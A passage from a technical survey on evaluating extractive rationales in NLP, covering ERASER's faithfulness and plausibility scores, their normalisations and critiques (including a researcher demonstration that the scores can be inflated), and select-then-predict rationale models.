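When RoBERTa received only the marked text, its confidence fell by an average of 0.23 on e-SNLI and 0.15 on MultiRC. In five of the six datasets, human marks had worse sufficiency for RoBERTa than for two simpler classifiers, logistic regression and random forests. Their comprehensiveness was better for RoBERTa, at 0.3 to 0.5, than for the simpler classifiers, where it was very low. Perhaps the simpler classifiers' confidence changes less no matter which text one deletes, which would improve sufficiency and worsen comprehensiveness.

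Carton and colleagues correct for such differences with what they call the null difference, the fall in confidence when the model receives an empty text instead of the full one. With sufficiency defined as a fall, their corrected scores are:

normalised sufficiency = 1 − sufficiency / null difference

normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / null difference

Normalised sufficiency and comprehensiveness are both limited to between 0 and 1, and higher is better. In the invented film-review example, the model gave "negative" a probability of 0.98 on the full text and 0.50 on an empty one, so the null difference is 0.48. The highlight "extraordinarily horrendous" had a sufficiency of 0.03, which normalises to 0.94, and a comprehensiveness of 0.17, which normalises to 0.35.

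The correction matters most for harmless comments. One WikiAttack comment reads "makes sense . have a good one .", and the annotator marked nothing. When the model received this empty highlight, its confidence in "no attack" fell by only 0.029, which would count as excellent sufficiency without the correction. The null difference is also 0.029, so the normalised score is 0. Across the dataset, normalisation showed that the marks on harmless comments were barely more informative than no marks. It also removed most of the gap in comprehensiveness between FEVER's supported and refuted claims, which suggests that the gap came from the model's bias towards one label.

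A model's confidence can fall without changing the label it predicts, so Carton and colleagues also measured accuracy. They compared RoBERTa trained and tested on full texts with two versions tested only on marked text, one trained on full texts and the other on marked text. In four of the six datasets, at least one of these two versions was more accurate than the full-text version. On MultiRC, the model trained on full texts became more accurate when it received only the marked sentences, even though its confidence fell. On e-SNLI, its accuracy dropped significantly in the same test, but the model trained on marked text was more accurate than the full-text version.

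RoBERTa also did better on the film reviews with marked text, although Zaidan and colleagues had found that training on the marks alone gave poor results. The results probably differ because RoBERTa received marked text during testing as well.

These gains don't prove that the marks contain the whole reason for the label. Annotators who know that a review is negative will mark its complaints and skip its praise, so their selection already reflects the answer. The marking rules in e-SNLI make the label even easier to guess, because a pair with only words from the second sentence marked is probably neutral. A model trained on marked text could learn this without understanding either sentence. Carton and colleagues acknowledge that differences in marking between labels probably affected their e-SNLI results.

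**Removing marks at random.** Carton and colleagues also removed a growing share of the marked words from each highlight and plotted the two normalised scores, which they call fidelity curves. How quickly each score drops indicates how the marked words relate to one another:

| Sufficiency drops | Comprehensiveness drops | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Quickly | Quickly | Each marked word matters |
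| Slowly | Quickly | Marked words repeat the same evidence |
| Slowly | Slowly | Many marked words are irrelevant |
| Quickly | Slowly | Marked words depend on one another |

The rule requiring two cues would produce the last pattern. If only one of the two cues is marked, that cue is not sufficient for the label on its own, but deleting it still changes the label.

The film reviews, SST and WikiAttack mostly showed repeated evidence. In e-SNLI and MultiRC, the marked words appeared to depend on one another, as expected from MultiRC's questions. FEVER's two scores both dropped quickly. Carton and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant words, but under their own scheme such a drop means that each marked word matters.

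The curves are therefore some evidence that the text people mark can include facts a model uses together, but Carton and colleagues caution that six datasets are too few to separate the effect of the task from the effect of the instructions.

### Neutral pairs and harmless comments

Wiegreffe and Marasović concluded that highlights can't justify the label for neutral e-SNLI pairs or harmless WikiAttack comments, the two groups whose marks had the most worrying sufficiency in these results.

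A comment is harmless because it contains no attack, so even more careful annotators could not have marked a specific passage as the reason. On average, the marks cover less than 5% of a harmless comment and 35% of one that contains an attack.

For neutral pairs, Wiegreffe and Marasović argue that the marks were only a step towards the written explanation, which justifies the label. But the marking rule also made these highlights worse than necessary. In one pair, the first sentence describes a child on a swing with a woman standing behind her, and the second describes a young mother playing with her daughter. The written explanation is "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother." Marking all four nouns would have shown the problem quite well, but annotators could mark only "daughter" and "mother", the two from the second sentence. Camburu and colleagues set this rule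 to emphasize that the relation runs in one direction and to stop workers from confusing the two sentences.

RoBERTa also learned a bias towards "neutral", although e-SNLI has about equal numbers of each label. This makes the null difference small for neutral pairs, and dividing by it makes their scores unstable. The poor results for neutral pairs are therefore due partly to missing reasons, partly to the marking rule and partly to the model's bias.

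Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend checking whether highlighting can explain a label before collecting or using highlights for that label. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) describes e-SNLI as having highlights only for the entailment and contradiction labels.

### Marks beside written explanations

In e-SNLI, annotators explained a label that someone else had chosen. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) had annotators choose their own labels in *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations*. They collected at least ten responses, from a pool of 48 annotators, to each of 122 sentence pairs, most of which came from earlier work on disagreement. Each annotator picked one or more labels, wrote an explanation, and marked the words most important to it.

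On average, people's explanations mention 57% of the words they marked, even though they were told to mark words the explanation mentioned. Some of the rest is noise, since many people marked whole clauses and then discussed only a few words. The figure may also miss paraphrases, such as "big" for a marked "large", and it doesn't measure how much of the explanation was missing from the marked words.

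Agreement on what to mark was low. Jiang and colleagues measured a Krippendorff's alpha that averaged 0.22 overall and was between 0.25 and 0.31 among people who had chosen the same label. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. These values are far below e-SNLI's kappa of 0.743, but the two measures aren't directly comparable. The e-SNLI annotators were all given the same label for each example and strict rules for marking, and the sentences they marked describe simple scenes. The annotation tool may also have lowered agreement. Jiang and colleagues let people mark text by dragging, and they cite a 2022 study by Sullivan and colleagues in which agreement rose when annotators had to click each word separately.

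People can also mark the same words but disagree on the label and the reasons for it. In one pair, the first sentence mentions a metaphor devised by a manipulator, and the second says that the manipulator created the simile. Three annotators marked the same two words, "metaphor" and "simile", but chose three different labels. One thought that every metaphor is a simile, another that they are different things but the manipulator might have created both, and the third that the second sentence names the wrong type of speech. All three found the words the answer depends on, but only their written explanations show how they understood the relation between those words.

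### What annotation leaves out

Annotators can explain why they think a label is right. They usually haven't seen the model that will later predict it, so their marks can't show how that model decides.

In an e-SNLI pair tested by Carton and colleagues, the model needed the words an annotator had marked, but those words weren't enough to support its prediction. In the first sentence a man sits on a couch, and in the second he is "laying down" on it. The annotator marked "sits" and "laying", a sensible choice because nobody does both at once. The model's confidence fell by 0.999 when those two words were removed, and by 0.998 when it received only those two words.

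Carton and colleagues attribute the model's failure to its not having learned that sitting and lying down exclude each other. It may also have failed because two isolated words are so unlike the sentence pairs it was trained on. The marked words are the same under either explanation, so finding out which is right would take more tests on the model, such as replacing the couch or the man while keeping both verbs.

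## How rationales are scored: the ERASER benchmark and its critics

Researchers used to test rationale methods on different datasets with different scores, which made the methods hard to compare. DeYoung and colleagues converted seven datasets in which people had marked rationales to one format and proposed a common set of scores. They named the benchmark ERASER, for Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning.

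DeYoung et al. presented ERASER's scores as a first attempt. They called their ranking a "results board" instead of a leaderboard, favored no single score, and published the test sets partly because they didn't consider the choice of metrics settled.

| Dataset | Task | Examples | Average tokens per document | Average tokens per marked passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Effect of a treatment in a medical trial | 9,889 | 4,761 | 39.3 |
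| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles | 10,661 | 3,583 | 110.2 |
| Movie Reviews | Positive or negative | 2,000 | 774 | 7.7 |
| FEVER | Claim supported or refuted | 110,190 | 327 | 31.3 |
| MultiRC | Whether a candidate answer is true | 32,091 | 303 | 21.5 |
| CoS-E | Common-sense multiple choice | 10,917 | 28 | 7.4 |
| e-SNLI | Entailment, contradiction or neutral | 568,939 | 16 | 1.8 |

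The passage lengths are for the training data. DeYoung and colleagues found that no off-the-shelf model suited documents and marks of such different sizes.

### Agreement with people

Three of ERASER's scores measure plausibility by comparing the text a model selects with the text human annotators marked. In the sixteen-word film review, for example, annotators might mark "extraordinarily horrendous" and "waste any more words on it", while a model selects "is extraordinarily horrendous" and "on it".

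Overlap F1 compares whole passages. The overlap between two passages is the number of tokens they share divided by the number they cover together, and a selected passage matches a marked one if their overlap is above 0.5. The first selection has an overlap of 2/3 (0.67) with a marked passage, so it matches, but the second has an overlap of only 2/6 (0.33), so it doesn't. Precision is the fraction of the model's passages that match, and recall is the fraction of the annotators' passages that the model found. Both are 0.5 here, so F1, which is 2PR / (P + R), is also 0.5.

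Token F1 does the same with single tokens. Four of the model's five tokens are among the eight marked tokens, so precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.62. If the model had selected "more words on it" instead of "on it", token F1 would rise to 0.80, but overlap F1 would double to 1.0 because the second passage would be over the threshold.

For methods that give every token an importance score instead of selecting a fixed set, ERASER uses the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold for selecting tokens is lowered. The area is 1 if every marked token scores higher than every unmarked one.

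### Averaging over several lengths

Importance scores also don't determine how many tokens to remove or keep when measuring comprehensiveness and sufficiency. ERASER sometimes cuts the ranking at the average length of the human-marked rationales in that dataset. It also offers a measure that removes or keeps the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens and averages the results. DeYoung and colleagues call this average the "area over the perturbation curve", or AOPC.

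Here is an example with invented probabilities for a 100-word review. On the full text, the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.98.

| Top-ranked words | p after removing them | Fall | p when keeping only them | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
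| Average | | 0.29 | | 0.13 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.29 (higher is better) and sufficiency is 0.13 (lower is better). The published formula also counts a step with nothing removed and divides by six, which would reduce comprehensiveness to 0.24. In texts as short as e-SNLI's, 1% and 5% are both less than one word, so the first two steps depend on rounding.

The average measures a ranking of all the words, not any particular highlight. A reader who sees only the top ten words can't tell from an average of 0.29 how well those ten score.

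### What the 2020 baselines scored

DeYoung and colleagues tested a pipeline in which one copy of the language model BERT selects text and a second copy predicts the label from that text. Its overlap F1 was 0.835 on FEVER and 0.704 on e-SNLI, but only 0.075 on Movie Reviews and 0.052 on BoolQ.

Part of this contrast comes from the length of the marked passages, because the pipeline selects whole sentences on these documents. In FEVER, a sentence has about 27 tokens and a marked passage about 31, so selecting the right sentence usually produces a match. In BoolQ, a sentence has about 20 tokens and a marked passage about 110, so a single sentence falls far below the 0.5 threshold. In Movie Reviews, the sentences are too long to match the marked passages. Length doesn't explain the whole contrast, because a pipeline that always chose one correct sentence in BoolQ would have a token F1 of roughly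 0.31. The actual figure was 0.134, so the pipeline must often have chosen the wrong text.

Models that labeled text accurately also didn't necessarily select the passages people had marked as rationales. On Movie Reviews, a version of Lei and colleagues' model trained without those marks reached a label F1 of 0.920 and an overlap F1 of 0.012. Training it on the marks raised overlap F1 to 0.124 and slightly lowered label F1, to 0.914.

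The next table compares three ways of ranking tokens for one model per dataset. Attention uses the weights the network applies when it combines tokens. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the text and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. The random ranking is averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | Agreement: attention | LIME | Random | Comprehensiveness: attention | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
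| Evidence Inference | 0.506 | 0.014 | 0.014 | −0.002 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| BoolQ | 0.525 | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.417 | 0.280 | 0.259 | 0.129 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| FEVER | 0.235 | 0.291 | 0.244 | 0.037 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| MultiRC | 0.244 | 0.208 | 0.186 | 0.036 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| CoS-E | 0.606 | 0.544 | 0.594 | 0.080 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| e-SNLI | 0.395 | 0.513 | 0.357 | 0.105 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

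Agreement here is the area under the precision-recall curve. Attention agreed best with people on five of the seven datasets, while LIME had better comprehensiveness than attention on all seven. The difference between plausibility and faithfulness was clearest for Evidence Inference, where attention ranked the marked tokens far above chance but removing its top tokens had no effect on the model's confidence. However, that model was weak, with a label F1 of 0.429. DeYoung and colleagues used an older kind of network for Evidence Inference and BoolQ because the documents were too long for BERT in this experiment.

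These scores are hard to interpret without the random column. An agreement of 0.606, for example, is only slightly better than the 0.594 that random rankings get on the same dataset. On FEVER, attention agreed with people slightly less than random rankings did, and its sufficiency was the same as theirs (0.122). On e-SNLI, attention's sufficiency was worse than random, at 0.583 against 0.487.

### What never enters the test

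DeYoung and colleagues deleted FEVER's "not enough information" claims and its claims with support in more than one document. They also deleted CoS-E questions whose rationale was missing or couldn't be matched automatically to the text, and Evidence Inference questions for which no evidence had a recorded location. They left out the free-text explanations in both CoS-E and e-SNLI.

Each decision is reasonable for a benchmark of extractive rationales, since overlap can only be computed against a marked passage. But together they remove many of the cases that matter for the two doubts about highlights. The deleted FEVER claims include those that require combining documents and those whose label depends on an absence. For a CoS-E question, an annotator could state the missing common-sense fact in the free-text explanation.

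ERASER keeps some hard cases, including e-SNLI's neutral pairs and medical trials in which a treatment had no significant effect. It also keeps MultiRC, whose questions each require several sentences to answer, but the supporting sentences are marked for each question rather than each answer. DeYoung and colleagues turned each candidate answer into a separate true-or-false example, so correct and incorrect answers to the same question have the same reference rationale. Even a perfect match with that rationale would not show how a model told the two answers apart.

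ERASER's agreement scores measure how well a model finds supporting passages in examples where people had already found some. They therefore can't show whether highlights explain predictions that depend on combined facts or on reasons outside the text.

### Deleted text and unfamiliar inputs

The usual objection to the faithfulness scores is that a model's confidence may fall because the text is broken, not because evidence is missing. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this argument is too weak. For a given trained model, they say, the cause is clear, since someone replaced the words and the output changed. Their own objection is that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data. If the model never saw fragments in training, its response to them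 depends largely on things like the random numbers used to initialise the network.

In one thought experiment, a BERT model learns to classify the sentiment of single words. To test a word's importance, one replaces it with a placeholder, which leaves only the placeholder as input. The model never saw that input in training, so its response is arbitrary, yet that response becomes part of every score.

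To see how much the method of removal matters, Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on two datasets and removed 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens at random. They compared five methods:

- replacing each token with a placeholder
- cutting it out, as ERASER does
- setting its vector to zero
- blocking the network's attention to it
- filling the gap with likely words and averaging the predictions.

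Using placeholders and blocking attention reduced accuracy the least. On short film-review snippets, zeroing the vectors lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using placeholders did, and cutting tokens out lowered RoBERTa's by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention did. The same highlight could therefore get different scores depending on how researchers delete words.

Their solution is to train the model on fragments as well as full texts. For each training text, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy on full texts by 0.7 points on average across six datasets and improved accuracy on fragments by up to 22.9 points. It also nearly eliminated the differences between the removal methods they retested.

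The repair changed the explanation scores considerably. These are the results for LIME with BERT, converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, ordinary training | With fragments | Sufficiency, ordinary training | With fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| BoolQ | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.48 | 0.34 | −0.16 | −0.15 |
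| FEVER | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MultiRC | 0.40 | 0.29 | −0.05 | −0.06 |

Comprehensiveness fell on all five datasets. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs had made the score easier to optimise, because they make it easier to find a deletion that pushes the model's confidence to an extreme. That is probably part of the explanation, but a model trained on fragments may also learn to use more of the text, in which case removing a few words really would matter less.

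The repair also requires retraining a finished model, which produces a different model from the one that needed explaining. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that it may not remove all of the random influence. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) goes further and makes familiarity with masked text part of the definition of faithfulness, so a deletion test is valid only if the model saw such text in training.

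Other researchers have changed how words are deleted. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) describes "soft" versions of both scores, which can remove a word partially instead of only keeping or deleting it, as more robust than the originals. But *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that the soft scores can penalise an explanation method unfairly because different methods remove different amounts of information, and proposes correcting for the expected loss of information.

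### Models that combine their evidence differently

Averaged scores also depend on how a model combines its evidence, even when the explanation is the best possible. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues show this in *Normalized AOPC* (2024) with small artificial models that use four cues, all present in the input. They remove the cues one at a time and average the fall in the model's output over the four steps. They remove the most important cue first to measure comprehensiveness, and the least important first to measure sufficiency.

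One model adds 0.7 if cue 1 or cue 2 is present and 0.3 if cue 3 or cue 4 is present. The other requires both cues in each pair. Edin and colleagues tried every possible order of removal to find the best scores:

| Rule within each pair | Best comprehensiveness | Best sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Either cue is enough | 0.60 | 0.325 |
| Both cues are required | 0.925 | 0.65 |

The best sufficiency for the second model comes from removing cues 3, 4, 1 and 2 in that order. The output falls by 0.3, 0.3, 1 and 1, an average of 0.65. In the first model, removing one cue from each pair has no effect, so the falls are 0, 0, 0.3 and 1, an average of 0.325.

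In compositional reasoning, a model that needs several facts at once will lose confidence as soon as one is missing, so its averaged sufficiency will look poor even if the ranking is perfect. A bad score on a multi-fact question may mean either that the highlight is bad or that the model combined the facts. Carton and colleagues' correction for the response to an empty text doesn't help, because both models' confidence falls by 1 when every cue is gone.

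Edin and colleagues instead rescale each score between the lowest and highest values possible for that model and input:

normalised score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

On short Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, the highest possible comprehensiveness score averaged about 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first model but mediocre for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that compared unadjusted scores across models.

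They then checked how rescaling changes rankings, using a correlation in which 1 means the same order. On one set of news articles, the correlation between the old and new comprehensiveness rankings was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for explanation methods applied to the same model. So rescaling mostly preserves comparisons between methods on one model but may not preserve comparisons between models.

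Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of removal, which is impossible for long texts. An approximate search took about ten minutes per 512-token text with BERT. The news articles needed a search 200 times as wide as the other datasets did, perhaps because several words had to be removed together before the prediction changed, though Edin and colleagues didn't confirm this.

### Raising the score without changing the predictions

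Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed a way to deliberately raise both faithfulness scores. Their method works because a highlight alone, or a text with the highlight removed, is easy to distinguish from a complete document.

They trained a second model to recognize which of these it had received and, for a fragment, which label the highlight belonged to. They then put it in front of the original model:

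- If the input is a complete text, the original model answers as usual.
- If the input is only the highlight, the system gives the predicted label a probability of 1.
- If the input is the text without the highlight, the system gives that label a probability of 0.

Hsia and colleagues define sufficiency with the opposite sign from ERASER, as p(rationale alone) − p(full text), so higher is better. When they add this to comprehensiveness, p(full text) cancels out, leaving p(rationale alone) − p(text without the rationale), which can't be higher than 1.

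| Explanation method | Movie Reviews, before | After | BoolQ, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| LIME | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

Label F1 stayed at 92.4 on Movie Reviews and 58.4 on BoolQ throughout. For LIME on BoolQ, comprehensiveness rose from 0.09 to 0.73 and sufficiency from 0.08 to 0.26 (from −0.08 to −0.26 on ERASER's scale). A model that answered yes/no questions poorly thus reached the maximum summed faithfulness score. On FEVER and MultiRC, the method sometimes misidentified complete texts, and label F1 dropped by up to 1.5 points.

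The scores correctly describe how the combined system responds to fragments, and nobody would build such a system by accident. But users want to know how it handles complete documents, and there neither the predictions nor the highlights changed. Hsia and colleagues also argue that a benchmark should be safe to optimise: efforts to do well on it should produce better technology, and here they produced only a better score. Training on fragments wouldn't prevent the trick, because the detector is separate from the original model.

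They also defeated EVAL-X, a test designed to catch a related problem, in which the choice of highlighted words encodes the label. EVAL-X trains a separate model on randomly masked texts and checks whether that model can predict the label from the highlight. If a system highlights a period for every positive review and a comma for every negative one, the separate model shouldn't be able to predict the label from the punctuation.

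Hsia and colleagues defeated this check by highlighting the words in the review that were most typical of the predicted label in the training data. With ten words, the separate model was right 83.7% of the time, and with 100 words 92.4%, compared with 92.5% for the original classifier on full texts. The method uses only the classifier's predicted label to choose the words, so they reveal nothing about how the classifier reached it, though a word like "horrendous", which is typical of negative reviews, may well look like good evidence.

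### New kinds of text and the random baseline

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained BERT on each of six review datasets and tested it on two others. They found that the faithfulness scores of its explanations often rose on the other datasets. They had expected the explanations to become less faithful, just as a model usually becomes less accurate on texts from a different source.

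Here are some of their results for the model trained on Yelp reviews. Both scores are normalised, and higher is better. Scaled attention multiplies attention weights by their gradients, and DeepLift compares the network's activity on the input with its activity on a blank one.

| Test data | Label F1 | Sufficiency: scaled attention | Random | Comprehensiveness: DeepLift | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
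| Yelp | 96.9 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| SST | 86.8 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| IMDB | 88.6 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

On SST, scaled attention's sufficiency rose by 0.13, but random selections improved by 0.18, so its lead over them shrank. DeepLift's comprehensiveness also rose on both new datasets, but its lead over random selections was 0.04 every time. The model had become more sensitive to deletion in general, and the explanations were no better than before.

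Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend trusting a method on new kinds of text only if it beats random selections, and treating a larger lead as a sign of greater faithfulness. Of their five methods, only scaled attention always beat random selections. In one test on grocery reviews, random selections had a comprehensiveness of 0.27, higher than plain attention (0.22) and DeepLift (0.25).

*ICE* (2026) applies the same idea to reasoning steps written by ten language models. ERASER's comprehensiveness and ICE's comparison with random tokens disagreed in 44% of 120 combinations of model, task and score. In 92% of those disagreements, only ERASER's score was favorable. Removing almost anything had damaged the output, so random tokens also scored highly. These results concern written reasoning, not highlights of an input. Both percentages also depend on counting any ERASER score above 0.5 as favorable,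 a cut-off that DeYoung and colleagues never set.

Researchers have also used random explanations to test the metrics. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) measures "diagnosticity", which is how often a metric scores an explanation from an established method higher than a random one. This assumes that the established method's explanation is more faithful, so a metric is penalized even when it is right to score the random one higher.

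### ERASER's scores since 2020

Researchers still use ERASER. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families on ERASER's film reviews and e-SNLI pairs, and uses the human annotations to check whether the models' edits focus on relevant text. In *Tree-of-Evidence*, Nnamdi, Marteau and colleagues (2026) apply ERASER's two faithfulness scores to hospital data, where the rationale is a set of report excerpts and hourly measurements.

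It is hard to say how much the scores have improved since 2020, because later researchers have kept their names but changed the calculations. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses the logarithm of the probability, so a fall from 0.98 to 0.49 counts the same as a fall from 0.02 to 0.01. *DocXEval* (2026), a framework for documents that combine text and images, starts from an empty input and adds features back in order of importance.

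| Work | Amount removed or kept | Better sufficiency | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeYoung and colleagues | 1, 5, 10, 20, 50% | Lower | None |
| Hase and colleagues | 5, 10, 20, 50% | Lower | Never removes the question or claim |
| Chrysostomou and Aletras | 2, 10, 20, 50% | Higher | Corrects for an empty input |
| Hsia and colleagues | 10% | Higher | Reverses the sign |
| Edin and colleagues | Every step | Lower | Rescales to each model's limits |
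| *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations* | 1 to 5 tokens, or 1 to 5% | Lower | Uses log-probabilities |
| *DocXEval* | Every step | Lower | Adds features to an empty input |
| Nnamdi and colleagues | A few pieces of evidence | Higher | Reports predictive performance on the evidence alone |

LIME's comprehensiveness scores on BoolQ vary widely between studies. DeYoung and colleagues reported 0.028, Hsia and colleagues reported 0.09, and Hase and colleagues reported 0.52 with ordinary training. The studies differed in their underlying models, how much text they removed and how they removed it, so the higher scores are not evidence of progress.

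Hase and colleagues also showed that one can search directly for rationales with high scores. Their method makes small changes to a selection and keeps those that improve the score, using at most about 1,000 runs of the model. On BoolQ, it reached a comprehensiveness of 0.73, compared with 0.52 for LIME on the same models. Because the score depends so much on how the model responds to fragments of text, the higher score may only mean that the search found a more effective way to disrupt the model, rather than a more faithful explanation.

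Recent surveys advise against relying on one score. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls the consistency between faithfulness metrics questionable, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends reporting several metrics and any disagreements between them. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) reports many scores but also adds token F1, overlap F1, comprehensiveness and negative sufficiency into one total. A method can raise that total by matching human marks more closely, even if its own marks become a worse guide to what the model used.

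## Models trained to select their own rationale, and what leaks past the selection

Deletion scores estimate which words a finished model depends on. A select-then-predict model instead limits the words available for prediction. Its selector takes the whole text and chooses some of the words, and its predictor receives only those words and outputs the label. No deletion test is needed to identify the predictor's input.

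### Learning to select without marked examples

Lei and colleagues trained such a model on beer reviews whose writers had also rated the beer's appearance, smell and palate. The selector had no human marks to imitate. For each review, training works like this:

1. The selector reads the review and gives every word a probability of being kept.
2. It draws a mask at random from those probabilities.
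3. The predictor receives only the kept words and predicts the rating.
4. A cost adds the prediction error to a charge for long or scattered selections.
5. Both parts change slightly to lower the average cost.

With zₜ as the mask entry for word t, the cost is:

cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The two sums count kept words and switches, as in the compactness condition. Training minimizes the expected cost over all the masks the selector might draw.

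Lei and colleagues tried values of λ₁ from 0.0002 to 0.0004 and set λ₂ to twice λ₁. With λ₁ at 0.0003, keeping "extraordinarily horrendous" in the sixteen-word film review (two words, two switches) would add a penalty of 0.0018. Also keeping "waste any more words on it" would raise the penalty to 0.0042, so those six words are worth keeping only if they reduce the squared error by more than 0.0024. For comparison, networks that read the full beer reviews had an average squared error of about 0.009, on ratings scaled from 0 to 1.

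Step 2 makes the selector hard to train. Neural networks normally learn by calculating how a tiny change in each parameter would change the loss. A tiny change in the selector might raise a word's probability of being kept from 0.60 to 0.61, but the sampled entry is still 0 or 1 and usually doesn't change. The calculation therefore doesn't show how to adjust the selector. Averaging over every possible mask would solve this, but a beer review of average length (145 words) has more than 10⁴³ of them.

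Lei and colleagues used REINFORCE, a method that needs only a few sampled masks. It relies on an identity for the gradient of the expected cost with respect to the selector's parameters θ:

gradient = E[ cost × ∂ log p(z | x) / ∂θ ]

Here p(z | x) is the probability that the selector draws mask z for text x. Suppose it draws one mask with a loss of 0.01 and another with a loss of 0.25. The update pushes against the second mask 25 times as hard, so the first becomes relatively more likely. But the loss is computed for the whole mask. If a mask keeps one useful word and five useless ones, the update gives all six the same weight, which makes the gradient estimates noisy and training unstable.

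### Three ways around the sampling problem

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replace the yes-or-no draw with one that can give exactly 0, exactly 1 or anything in between. They call its distribution HardKuma. The selector gives each word two positive numbers, a and b, which turn a random number u between 0 and 1 into a mask entry:

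k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a)

z = −0.1 + 1.2k, cut off at 0 and 1

With a and b both at 0.5, z is 0 when u is 0.1, about 0.58 when u is 0.5, and 1 when u is 0.9. All the randomness is in u, which doesn't depend on the selector, so training can hold u fixed and calculate how a small change in a or b would move z. Only draws that land strictly between 0 and 1 provide this signal.

A mask value between zero and one passes a weakened version of the word to the predictor. Such values can occur after training too, and a word counts as selected even if the predictor barely receives it.

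On the beer reviews, HardKuma selected text more precisely than earlier methods. The table gives precision as the percentage of selected words that came from a sentence about the right aspect. The methods selected 13% or 14% of the words for appearance and 7% for the other two aspects.

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on words and word pairs | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
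| Attention | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Selector trained with REINFORCE | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |
| Selector trained with HardKuma | 98.1 | 96.8 | 89.8 |

These figures are less impressive than they look. The human marks cover whole sentences, so a comma in the sentence about appearance counts as a correct selection, just as "ruby red-amber" does. Lei and colleagues also trained on reviews chosen to make the aspects easier to separate. In the full collection, the ratings for different aspects had an average correlation of 63.5%, so a selector trained on it could have predicted the smell rating from praise of the color.

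On SST with five sentiment levels, a HardKuma model that kept about 40% of the text reached 45.8% test accuracy. The REINFORCE version reached 42.2%, and a model given the full text reached 47.4%.

Bastings and colleagues handled natural language inference differently, because selecting from two sentences independently makes little sense when the label depends on both. They started with a network that compares every word of one sentence with every word of the other, and used HardKuma to select among those comparisons. The network kept 8.5% of them, and accuracy fell from 86.5% to 85.5%. The output is a set of linked word pairs, which, unlike an ordinary highlight, can connect "track" with "yard" but doesn't show why the two conflict.

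Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, select whole sentences. An information bottleneck is a compressed version of the input that keeps as much as possible about the label and as little as possible about everything else. Their loss for one text is:

loss = −log p(label | kept sentences) + β Σ KL(pⱼ ‖ π)

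In practice they average the first term over sampled masks, using a smooth approximation of the draw for the same reason as Bastings and colleagues. In the second term, pⱼ is the probability of keeping sentence j, π is the share of text the designers want to keep, and KL measures how far apart the two are. If π is 0.2, the KL value is 0 for a sentence with a probability of 0.2, 1.15 for one with 0.9 and 0.18 for one with 0.01, before multiplying by β. A length penalty only favours shorter selections, whereas this term also penalises keeping too little. With a target of 20% on BoolQ, the bottleneck model kept 22% of the sentences on average and a model with a length penalty kept 4%.

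On five ERASER datasets, the bottleneck model scored between 0.4 and 7.0 points below a model given the full text. Training it with human-marked rationales for a quarter of the examples nearly closed the gap for FEVER and MultiRC, but not for the film reviews. Paranjape and colleagues left out e-SNLI and CoS-E, partly because those tasks often require common sense or world knowledge, so these results don't cover reasons outside the input.

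Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, avoid sampling altogether. Their method, FRESH, trains three components in sequence:

1. An ordinary classifier learns the task from full texts.
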